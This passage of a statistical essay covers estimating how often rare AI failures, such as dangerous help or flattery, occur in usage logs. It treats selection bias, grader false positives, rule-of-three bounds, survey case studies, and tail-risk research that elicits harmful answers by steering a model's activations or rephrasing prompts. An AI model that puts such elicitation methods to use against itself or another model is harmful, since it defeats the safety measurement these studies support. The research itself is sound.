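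Logs do much better here than in the earlier results. The log would give an estimate of 15,000 conversations a month with dangerous help when the true number is 10,000. That is a serious error for someone checking whether a new safeguard cut the rate by a fifth, but a minor one for someone who needs to know whether the failure happens once in a thousand conversations or once in a hundred thousand. To match that accuracy with a random sample, the company would have to grade about 400,000 conversations. Stratified sampling, which draws more heavily from suspicious-looking conversations and weights them back down, could reduce that number. Comparisons over time can be more accurate still, because the logged rate is about kp. If k hasn't changed, a doubling of the logged rate means that the rate in the traffic has doubled too.

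This reasoning assumes that k is moderate, but k can be more extreme for rare behaviours. A log that records 90% of traffic is very unlikely to miss every case of a behaviour that occurs in 10% of conversations. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000, the log would miss every case if just 1 in 10,000 of the unrecorded conversations showed it and none of the recorded ones did. A single business customer with an unusual product could cause this. A nearly complete log therefore offers less protection against missing a rare behaviour than against misjudging a common one.

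### When nobody finds a case

A team that finds no cases in a random sample can still put an upper limit on how common they are likely to be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no case is (1−p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If a random sample of n contains no cases, 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate.

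A sample of 1,000 conversations with no cases therefore rules out rates above 0.3%, which still allows up to three million cases a month on the hypothetical service. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 graded conversations with no cases, and ruling out rates above 1 in a million takes three million.

Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they also prefer it for side effects first reported by patients and doctors after a drug has gone on sale. Their guidance advises against estimating frequency from the rate of such reports, even though the rule of three may overstate how common the side effect is. An AI company faces the same choice between random audits and counts of user complaints. A random audit that finds no cases puts a loose upper limit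 on how often a behaviour occurs, but a count of complaints can't, because nobody knows what share of users complain.

*Missing data as data* recommends the rule for very large datasets, and suggests that no reported burglaries among 99% of a city's people is better evidence of safety than none among 10%. That is reasonable, but the rule assumes a random sample, and a log may not be one. If conversations with the behaviour are k times as likely to be recorded as others, the upper limit becomes 3/(nk), so it doubles when they are half as likely to be recorded. Without any assumption about k, a log that covers 99% of traffic and contains no cases shows only that the rate is at most 1%, which on the invented service is ten million conversations.

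The rule also assumes that the grader would recognise every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a grader catches only one case in five, 300,000 conversations with no flags give an upper limit of 5 in 100,000, and the team would need 1.5 million conversations with no flags to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

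### When false alarms outnumber the failures

Meng's identity takes every recorded value as correct. For rare behaviours, breaking that assumption can do far more damage than selection. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of other conversations it flags by mistake. *Specificity*, the term most papers use, is one minus the false positive rate. Writing s for sensitivity and a for the false positive rate, the measured rate is

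$$q = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. That accuracy would be very good for most tasks. Ten million random conversations contain about 1,000 cases, and the grader catches about 900 of them. It also flags about 10,000 conversations that don't contain the behaviour. The measured rate is therefore 10.9 in 10,000, about eleven times the true rate, and more than nine in ten flags are false. Grading a billion conversations would give about the same measured rate with a smaller margin of error.

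Selection hardly matters by comparison. If conversations with the behaviour were also 1.5 times as likely to reach the log, the measured rate would rise by only another 4%, because almost all flagged conversations are false alarms.

If flattery had a prevalence of 20%, the same grader would report 18.1%, which is a small error. When a behaviour is common, missed cases and false alarms can also offset each other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied whether AI recommenders suggest items that aren't in the catalogue. Its model grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together moved the rate by only four percentage points. When a behaviour is rare, there are too few real cases for the missed ones to cancel out the false alarms.

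Companies that run graders on live traffic have met this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes 21 model graders at the education company MagicSchool, reports that as a product matures and real failures become scarce, false positives far outnumber them even at a 1% false positive rate, and analysts get more flags than they can review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates the daily share of views that go to content that breaks a policy. It calculates that with a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate would be nearly twice the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts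 have checked the conspicuous cases.

### Correcting for the grader

If a team knows how often its grader errs, it can undo the effect on the rate. Solving the equation above for p gives a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{s-a}$$

In the example, subtracting the 0.1% false positive rate from the measured 0.109% and dividing by 0.899 gives back 1 in 10,000. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this correction needs. The grader must flag real cases at a different rate from other conversations, since otherwise its flags carry no information. The team also needs values for s and a that hold in the traffic it is measuring, not just in the examples it used to test the grader.

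Small errors in those values can badly distort the result. In a survey described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often produces negative rates, which are impossible, and that analysts often treat a test's accuracy as known when it is an estimate.

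The same problem arises in recent work on model graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to AI evaluations. It adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader, and a way of allocating expert labels that narrows the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that the interval can widen sharply when s and a are close together. It also notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader is equally accurate on all of them. The study of recommenders applied the correction to MovieLens, a film dataset, with only three labels for estimating specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

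*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from scientific reviewers were similar. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below 3.2%. This is sensible for a common outcome, but for a behaviour that occurs 1 in 10,000 times, the correction would return zero about half the time, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the behaviour never happens.

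By the rule of three, a grader that makes no mistakes on 300 harmless conversations probably has a false positive rate below 1%, but 1% is a hundred times the prevalence in the example. Experts would have to label about three million harmless conversations to bring the standard error of the corrected rate down to a fifth of the true rate. They could get the same precision without the grader by labelling 250,000 random conversations.

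Having the experts check the flags takes much less work. If they read 1,000 of the 10,900 flagged conversations, chosen at random, they would confirm about 83. That implies about 900 real cases among all the flags, with a standard error of 95. A thousand labels largely solve the false positive problem because they all go to flagged conversations, which include all the false positives.

Missed cases are harder to deal with, since they are among the nearly ten million conversations that the grader passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions, and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. At that sensitivity, a grader that reports a defect in 10% of cases could imply a true rate from 29% to 56%. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because it counts kinds of defect and not individual errors.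 The grader flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can produce an estimate of the true rate from zero flags.

Sensitivity is also easy to overstate. Teams usually measure it on cases they already know about, which tend to be easy to find. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by estimating both error rates on random subsamples of the traffic they are measuring. In production they normally publish the uncorrected rate, but they apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend. In the example here, the false positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate.

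### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A failure can occur once in 100,000 conversations in two ways. Every prompt might carry a 1-in-100,000 chance of it, since models generate text partly at random, or one prompt in 100,000 might trigger it every time. In the first case, a few hundred prompts are enough to detect the failure if a team can measure a very small probability for each one. In the second, a few hundred prompts will almost certainly not include one that triggers it.

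Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Part of that could be grader error, because a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 63% of the time. The study's grader must make fewer mistakes than that on some models, since it flagged any answer at all for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, but the researchers acknowledge it as a source of error.

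Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which is too few to check the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces.

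The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes an alternative that leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the sampling to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the behaviour.

Each of these probabilities applies to a single prompt, and rewording the prompt can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the rephrasing most likely to get a harmful answer. To estimate prevalence, a team would have to average such probabilities over a random sample of real prompts, which the researchers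 leave to future work.

The second case, where the risk comes from unusual prompts, calls for extrapolation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, and convert it to −log(−log p). The highest converted values tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. The researchers fit a line to the top ten values and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be.

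The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Forecasts of the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a given threshold, which is closer to a prevalence, were more accurate. Their average error was a factor of six or seven, even though too few test prompts had crossed the threshold to measure the share directly. Most of these tests tracked the probability of a specific phrase or keyword instead of grading whole answers.

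Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and Jones and colleagues reported that theirs were too low only 34% of the time. But Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on real prompts and found that its forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for 2,050 others.

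The prompts probably explain the difference. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from a single instruction, so the dangerous ones were more extreme versions of the ordinary ones. Real traffic contains many kinds of prompt, and a rare kind can behave quite differently from the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that the forecast tends to be too low when the test set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt. No method of extrapolation can help when the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones.

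The researchers propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. On toxic WildChat prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third. However, the method needs a large set of training prompts, and the researchers tested it only on kinds of prompt that the training had covered.

Extrapolation still requires a representative sample. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and suggest building test sets from past usage. But Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. So a log that differs only slightly from the full traffic could give a good estimate of the average conversation but a very poor forecast of the worst one.

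## Surveys whose true answer later became known

An analyst can calculate ρ only after learning the true answer, and no official body counts how often a chatbot flatters people. The direct tests of Meng's theory therefore come from surveys outside AI, on questions that an official count later answered. The two best-documented tests concern the 2016 US presidential election and the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

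### The vote for Trump in 2016

Meng used the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people by the polling firm YouGov. YouGov chose respondents from panels of volunteers so that together they resembled the US adult population. Some respondents did not vote, and including them would have made a comparison with the election result less accurate, so Meng's main analysis kept only the 35,829 whom public voter files confirmed as voters.

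The election supplied the one figure that is normally missing. For each state, Meng now had the survey's share for Trump, the official share, and the numbers of respondents and voters, so the error identity could be solved for ρ:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{survey share} - \text{official share}}{\sigma\,\sqrt{(1-f)/f}}$$

Suppose a state has four million voters, 1,000 of them are surveyed, and Trump gets 40% in the survey and 50% in the election. The square root is 63 and σ is 0.5, so ρ is −0.1 divided by 31.6, or about −0.003.

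The survey understated Trump's share in every state but not in Washington DC. The state values of ρ for Trump were almost all negative and centred near −0.005, while those for Hillary Clinton centred near zero. The two can differ because respondents could also say they were undecided or preferred a third candidate. Meng left the answers unweighted to measure who responds, not how well pollsters compensate for it. The calculation can't separate Trump voters who avoided the survey from those who took part but hid their choice, since both lower his share in the same way.

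The 2.3 million answers in Meng's best-known result are hypothetical. Meng guessed that all the polls before the election might together have reached 1% of the 231.6 million eligible voters, and asked how accurate that pool would be if its ρ were also −0.005. In a tied race, this ρ means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else report their choice. The pool would put Trump at 47.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the two are equally accurate. The pool's margin of error, calculated the usual way, would be about 0.06 points, and its estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the truth.

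Extrapolating from the real survey to the imagined pool is questionable. With a ρ near −0.005, the 35,829 confirmed voters were only as informative as about a dozen random ones, because they made up 0.026% of everyone who voted. The pool reaches 400 because the calculation keeps ρ fixed while the fraction of voters grows nearly fortyfold. In the real survey, that ρ implies that Trump's voters were only a little more than half as likely as others to be included. If that ratio had stayed fixed instead, 2.3 million answers would also have been as informative as about a dozen random ones. But pollsters weight their data before publishing, so a pool of published polls would probably have had a smaller ρ than these raw answers. The 400 is best read as an illustration of how much a small correlation can reduce the information in a large sample.

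Meng also tested the law of large populations by plotting each state's relative error against its number of voters on logarithmic scales. The law predicts a slope of 0.5, whereas random response would give a slope of 0. The slope for Trump was 0.44 (standard error 0.09), and the slope for Clinton was 0.15 (standard error 0.16), which is compatible with 0.

The usual 95% intervals contained Clinton's share in only 26 of 51 places. They contained Trump's only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, where few people vote. Large states had narrower intervals because they had more respondents, so the intervals' failure to contain Trump's share there does not mean that the survey missed by more points.

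A measurement of ρ from one election is more useful if ρ stays the same in the next. Chooi repeated the analysis on the 2024 edition of the survey and found an average ρ of −0.003 for Trump among confirmed voters, fairly close to 2016. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people were each only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters. Chooi then used the 2016 value to estimate the error in each state's 2024 figure and subtracted it. This correction used only information available before the vote, and it reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5.

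The correction is impressive, but Chooi warns that it probably worked because the two values happened to be similar, and that it could fail if the survey changes how it recruits people. *Post-2024 U.S. Presidential Election Analysis of Election and Poll Data* (2025) shows that polls also underestimated the Republican candidate in nearly all states in 2020, while the errors for Democrats followed a different pattern than in 2016. Trump was the Republican candidate in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so the bias may be specific to his supporters and a poor guide to elections without him.

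### Three surveys of vaccine uptake

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. Unlike the election study, it included a good small survey for comparison. It checked the surveys against the number of first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

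| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Invitations in the feeds of active Facebook users | Texts and emails to households on a government address list | Online panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet |
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Weighted for education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
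| Overestimate in mid-May 2021, in points | 17 | 14 | 4.2 |
| The same if the official count was 5% off | 14 to 20 | 11 to 17 | 1 to 7 |

All three surveys used random selection at some stage, but they differed in whom they could select and who answered. Facebook could invite only its active users. The Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for about 81% of the households on its list, and about one in 13 of the roughly one million people it contacted for a wave responded. Axios–Ipsos got answers from about half of the panel members it approached.

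Ten of the eleven Axios–Ipsos intervals contained the official figure, close to the expected 95%. The Household Pulse intervals excluded it in almost every wave, and the Delphi–Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on the study's chart.

The effective sample size can be calculated from the error. In mid-May, about 62% of adults had received a dose. A random sample of eight people would have a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 8), or 17 points, which equals the Delphi–Facebook error. A week of 250,000 responses therefore estimated national uptake about as accurately as eight random responses would. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the effective sample size was also below 10 in April.

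The official count was imperfect because states sent in some records late. The researchers found that the CDC's first figure for a given day typically rose by 5% to 6% over the following 40 days. They used a version that included these late records, then recalculated their results assuming it was still off by 5% or 10% in either direction. An error of 5% changes the results by only about three percentage points. The Facebook survey could have been right in May only if the CDC had missed more than a fifth of all vaccinated adults.

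Education explains part of the error. Even after weighting, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of the Facebook sample but 39% of the adult population, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse weighted for education and race, and its estimate was still far too high. The researchers also took one wave of Axios–Ipsos data and weighted it only by age and gender, to roughly imitate the Facebook method. This made the estimate one point worse, leaving it 2 points too high. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period, so recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting.

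Wording may be another reason. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and one of the possible answers was "Yes, I have received the vaccine". The other two surveys asked people directly about themselves. In *Big data, big problems*, Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, suggest that unvaccinated people may have found it easier to be honest when they could say that a relative had been vaccinated. They offer this only as one possibility, because nobody had tested the different wordings on the same population. Bradley and colleagues accept that wording may account for some of the difference.

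Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online polls, and two of them missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes a worse case in India. A telephone survey there selected people at random, reached about 2,700 a week and had a response rate of 55%. Its weighted sample matched the census closely on age, gender, education and rural residence. It still overestimated vaccine uptake by 14 percentage points on average, and a typical week's estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of nine people. The Indian version of the Facebook survey was 37 points too high, which made it as accurate as a random sample of two.

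*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared up to 50 German surveys with official vaccination records. Of the 34 that covered adults under 60, 29 missed the official rate by more than their uncertainty intervals allowed, and the median miss was 9.8 percentage points. Surveys that drew people at random and let them answer in more than one way, such as on paper or online, did best in this age group, with a median miss of 4 points. Random surveys conducted only by telephone or only online all overestimated the rate. Inviting people at random does not produce a random sample if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

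### Do trends and comparisons survive?

The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University designed its survey to detect local outbreaks within days, not to measure national vaccine uptake, and needed a huge sample to follow each large city and county separately. A survey that is always 10 points too high still gives the right change from one week to the next, because the bias cancels in the subtraction. In its description of the project, *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey*, the group concedes that smaller and more carefully built surveys would probably give more accurate estimates of levels, and says that the value of this one lies in trends and comparisons. Bradley and colleagues point out that the group had nevertheless published estimates of vaccine uptake levels.

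The Facebook survey's error grew, however, from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, and ρ rose too. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that this can happen without any change in people's chances of responding. In their example, the population has two equal groups. People in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated as people in the first, and a quarter as likely to answer the survey, so the first group supplies 80% of the answers. When 20% of the first group and 10% of the second are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey gives 18%, an error of 3 points. When those shares reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey gives 72%, an error of 12 points.

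This is a good answer to the charge that the survey was getting worse, but it weakens the claim about trends. A survey that always overstates the true rate by a fifth also overstates every increase by a fifth. The real data looked much like this. Yang and colleagues report that from early February to mid-May, official uptake rose from 16% to 62% and the Facebook estimate from 21% to 77%. The survey showed an increase of 56 points when the true increase was 46.

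The survey was far more accurate about change over a single week, with a median error of 0.7 points, against 12.8 for the level. The table shows how large a random sample would have been as accurate as the survey for each purpose. The figure for the whole rise is calculated from the percentages above, those for the rankings come from simulations by Reinhart and Tibshirani, and the others are medians from Yang and colleagues.

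| What the Facebook survey estimated | Random sample that would do as well |
|---|---|
| Share of adults vaccinated | 15 |
| Rise from February to May | about 40 at each end |
| Gap between women and men | 1,999 |
| Order of the states, late March | nearly 4,000 |
| Order of the states, summer | 15,000 to 20,000 |
| Change from one week to the next | 10,113 a week |

The weekly figure is high partly because small random samples are bad at measuring small changes. Official uptake rose by about 3.3 points a week. Two random samples of 1,000, taken a week apart, would estimate that change with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the Facebook survey was clearly better at measuring weekly change. But its weekly errors mostly went in the same direction, so fourteen errors of 0.7 points added up to an error of nearly 10 points for the whole rise. From late July, the survey erred in the opposite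 direction. Its estimate and that of Household Pulse levelled off while the official count kept rising.

The Facebook survey also ranked the states more accurately once their true rates differed more. Bradley and colleagues compared its ranking with the CDC's using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The correlation was 0.31 in March and 0.78 in May, which means the survey put about two thirds of all pairs of states in the right order in March and nearly nine tenths in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani argue that March was an unfair test because true rates were all between about 20% and 40%. In their simulations, even a random sample of 20,000 barely reached a correlation of 0.5 at that time.

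That argument seems right, and an Axios–Ipsos wave of 1,000 people averaged 20 per state, which is hardly enough to rank the states. An official deciding which states needed more vaccination clinics would have learned more from the Facebook survey by May. But the survey's state estimates were already 16 points too high on average in March, so they would have badly misled an official deciding whether a state had reached 70%.

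Comparisons between groups fall in between. The survey correctly showed that women were more likely than men to be vaccinated, but it put the typical gap at 5 points when the official figure was 7. Subtracting one group's rate from another's removes only the bias they share. If the men who answered were less representative of their group than the women were of theirs, some error remains.

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the estimated share of adults unwilling to be vaccinated, for which no official count exists. They used the Axios–Ipsos data to learn how unwillingness related to uptake, then combined that relationship with the CDC's count and the Facebook answers. The effective sample size rose from 13 to 7,896. However, the benchmark was a model built on the same Axios–Ipsos data, so the test partly compared the method with itself.

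### From surveys to AI logs

The results on trends apply to AI logs whenever the recording ratio stays steady. For a rare behaviour, the log then shows the right proportional change but the wrong change in percentage points. A ranking of several models is also fairly reliable if the models have similar ratios and their true rates are far apart. If one model serves mostly business customers and another serves mostly the public, there is little reason to expect similar ratios.

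The size of the bias does not carry over to usage logs, because a ρ of −0.005 describes how willing Trump's supporters were to answer a particular kind of survey. People decline surveys individually, for their own reasons, but a conversation is usually missing from a log because of a setting, a filter or a contract, any of which can exclude a whole group. Weighting cannot restore a group that has no conversations in the log, just as it could not make up for the people Household Pulse had no way to contact.

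Logging rules can also change overnight. The Delphi Group's defence relied on survey bias changing slowly, which is plausible for the habits of millions of people. An AI company, however, can change a default setting or sign a large customer in a single day, and the logged rate of a behaviour may then jump even though the model is the same. An analyst who sees a sudden change should check whether the logging rules changed that week before looking for a cause in the model.

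The company has one advantage over a pollster, because it wrote the rules for removing conversations and can often count how many each rule removed. The closest parallel to a survey refusal is a user who switches off data sharing. That choice may well be related to what the user talks about, and the company can't check by reading those conversations if it has promised not to.

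## Experiments on AI conversations with a known selection bias

No official count exists to check a usage log against, but researchers can build a test in which they know the true answer. They take a set of AI conversations that all have trusted grades, hide most of the grades, and reveal the rest through a biased selection process they designed. They can then measure how a given bias affects an estimate and whether proposed corrections work. Because the researchers choose the bias, these experiments can't show how biased real logs are.

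### Satisfaction ratings drawn with a skew

Kawano and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated every reply on a scale from 1 to 100. Each opening prompt went to up to four models, and the participant chose one to continue with. On every later turn, that model gave two replies and the participant chose between them. The researchers treat the resulting 68,371 rated replies as the whole population.

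Participants rated the replies they chose 81.7 on average and those they rejected 54.1. The researchers sampled chosen replies at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. This uneven sampling produces a bias about as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey panel.

The paper plots the bias without stating it in points, but it can be calculated from the sampling rule. Chosen replies make up about 39% of the population and would make up about 25% of the sample. The estimate is therefore about 61 when the truth is about 65, an error of roughly 3.7 points.

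Kawano and colleagues repeated the draw 100 times at each of several labeling budgets and estimated satisfaction separately for 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. The bias persisted as the budget grew, and coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell well below 95%. When 10% of replies have labels, the typical random error in one group is 2.5 points, so by a rough calculation a bias of 3.7 points would cut coverage to about 70%. When 20% have labels, the random error is 1.7 points, and the same calculation gives coverage of about 40%.

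At the 5% budget, the data defect correlation ρ was 0.029 in size. The paper doesn't convert this into an effective sample size, but Meng's formula does so directly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.05}{0.95 \times 0.029^2} \approx 63$$

By this arithmetic, about 3,400 labels estimate overall satisfaction about as accurately as 63 random ones would. The usual margin of error would be about one point either way, but the estimate is off by 3.7 points. Doubling the budget at the same recording ratio would still give an estimate only as accurate as one from 63 random labels.

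### Why an AI judge does not remove the bias

Kawano and colleagues note that prediction-powered inference does not fix selection bias. The method uses an AI judge's scores for every reply and corrects them by the judge's average error on the labelled replies, but the errors in a skewed sample differ from those in the population. They had GPT-5-nano predict each participant's rating from the conversation, which cost about six dollars for the whole dataset.

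The judge could contribute little because its scores differ by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected replies, while the participants' ratings differ by about 28. It therefore underrates chosen replies by about 23 points relative to rejected ones. A sample with too few chosen replies gives the wrong average for the judge's error, so using that average as a correction would reduce the bias only from about 3.7 points to 3.0. Meng's identity still applies, with the judge's error in place of the rating.

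Prediction-powered inference gives valid intervals even with a poor judge, though the intervals are wider. This guarantee requires the labelled and unlabelled units to come from the same population, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains. In the paper's tests on housing prices, every method, including the ordinary analysis that used only the observed prices, gave biased estimates when the chance that a price was missing depended on the price itself.

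The bias in the PRISM experiment has an easy correction that may not be available for a real log. The dataset records whether the participant chose each reply, and nothing else affected the sampling within a given budget. An analyst who knew this could remove the bias entirely by counting each labelled chosen reply 1.85 times. But the analyst could not tell from the ratings alone that choice was the right feature to weight by.

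### When recorded features explain the selection

An analyst who doesn't know the selection rule can try to model it from the company's records. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) combine such a model with predicted ratings. Their method is doubly robust, meaning that only one of the two needs to be right. They ask an AI judge to rate each reply as a person of a given age, gender or background would, and use these scores to help predict human ratings.

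The researchers tested the method on partly simulated versions of PRISM and of DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, while varying the strength of the bias. Two refined versions of prediction-powered inference had coverage well below the intended level as the bias grew. The doubly robust method kept valid coverage up to a larger bias than they did.

The method's main assumption is that, among people with the same recorded traits looking at the same text, those who don't rate it would have given similar ratings to those who do. In one of the researchers' examples, a crowdworker declines to rate highly sensitive content. If the sensitivity is apparent from the text, the method can correct for this by giving more weight to the sensitive replies that other workers did rate. It can't correct for it if, among workers with the same recorded traits, those most upset by a text are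 the ones who leave. The method also assumes that people with the same traits would rate the same content alike in the study and in deployment.

### Correcting thumbs up and thumbs down

Selection bias in user feedback is hard to correct because users' satisfaction may affect whether they respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to estimate the share of satisfactory replies from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Their system groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all traffic. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model, so data from other topics inform the estimates for topics with few clicks.

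Weighting by topic does not correct for dissatisfied users clicking more often than satisfied ones on the same topic. Suppose that 1,000 conversations on one topic produce 30 thumbs up and 70 thumbs down. These counts would result if 30% of the replies were satisfactory and everyone was equally likely to click. They would also result if 60% were satisfactory and 5% of satisfied users and 17.5% of dissatisfied ones clicked, or if 90% were satisfactory and the click rates were 3.3% and 70%.

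Write q for the share of satisfactory replies and k for the recording ratio, here how many times likelier a dissatisfied user is to click. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = k \times \frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}}$$

The data for the topic contain two counts, the number of clicks and the number that were positive, but there are three unknowns, quality and the two click rates. Morandi and Viswanathan supply the missing information with a prior, a range of plausible values chosen before seeing the data. In their main model, satisfied users click about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, and both figures can vary between topics. They deliberately keep the prior on quality vague.

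They tested the model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI replies with quality scores from GPT-4. Counting a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, the true share was 62.5%. They then hid the scores and simulated users who clicked honestly but unevenly, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click:

| Method | Estimate (truth: 62.5%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs up | 26.2% | not given |
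| Weighting by topic only | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| Two click rates, the same for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| Two click rates per topic, vague priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
| Two click rates per topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

In 50 repeats of the simulation, the interval from the last model always contained the true value, and the interval from topic weighting never did. But the last model's intervals were typically 40 points wide, even though the simulation used roughly 1,700 clicks. A random sample of about 23 correctly graded conversations would give an interval of the same width.

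The test was also kind to the model. The simulator drew satisfied users' click rates evenly between 2% and 12%, so they averaged 7%, which is where the prior was centred. The typical recording ratio was about 3.2, fairly close to the prior's 2.5. The researchers did vary the strongest possible ratio, and the pattern of errors is informative:

| Highest recording ratio in the simulation | Typical ratio | Error of raw share, in points | Error of informed model, in points |
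|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 36.3 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 43.0 | 12.9 |

The model did best where the typical ratio was near 2.5 and worse on either side. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to click than anyone else, the correction turned a small error into a large one. The correction still helps a lot under strong bias, but that improvement comes from a good guess about users.

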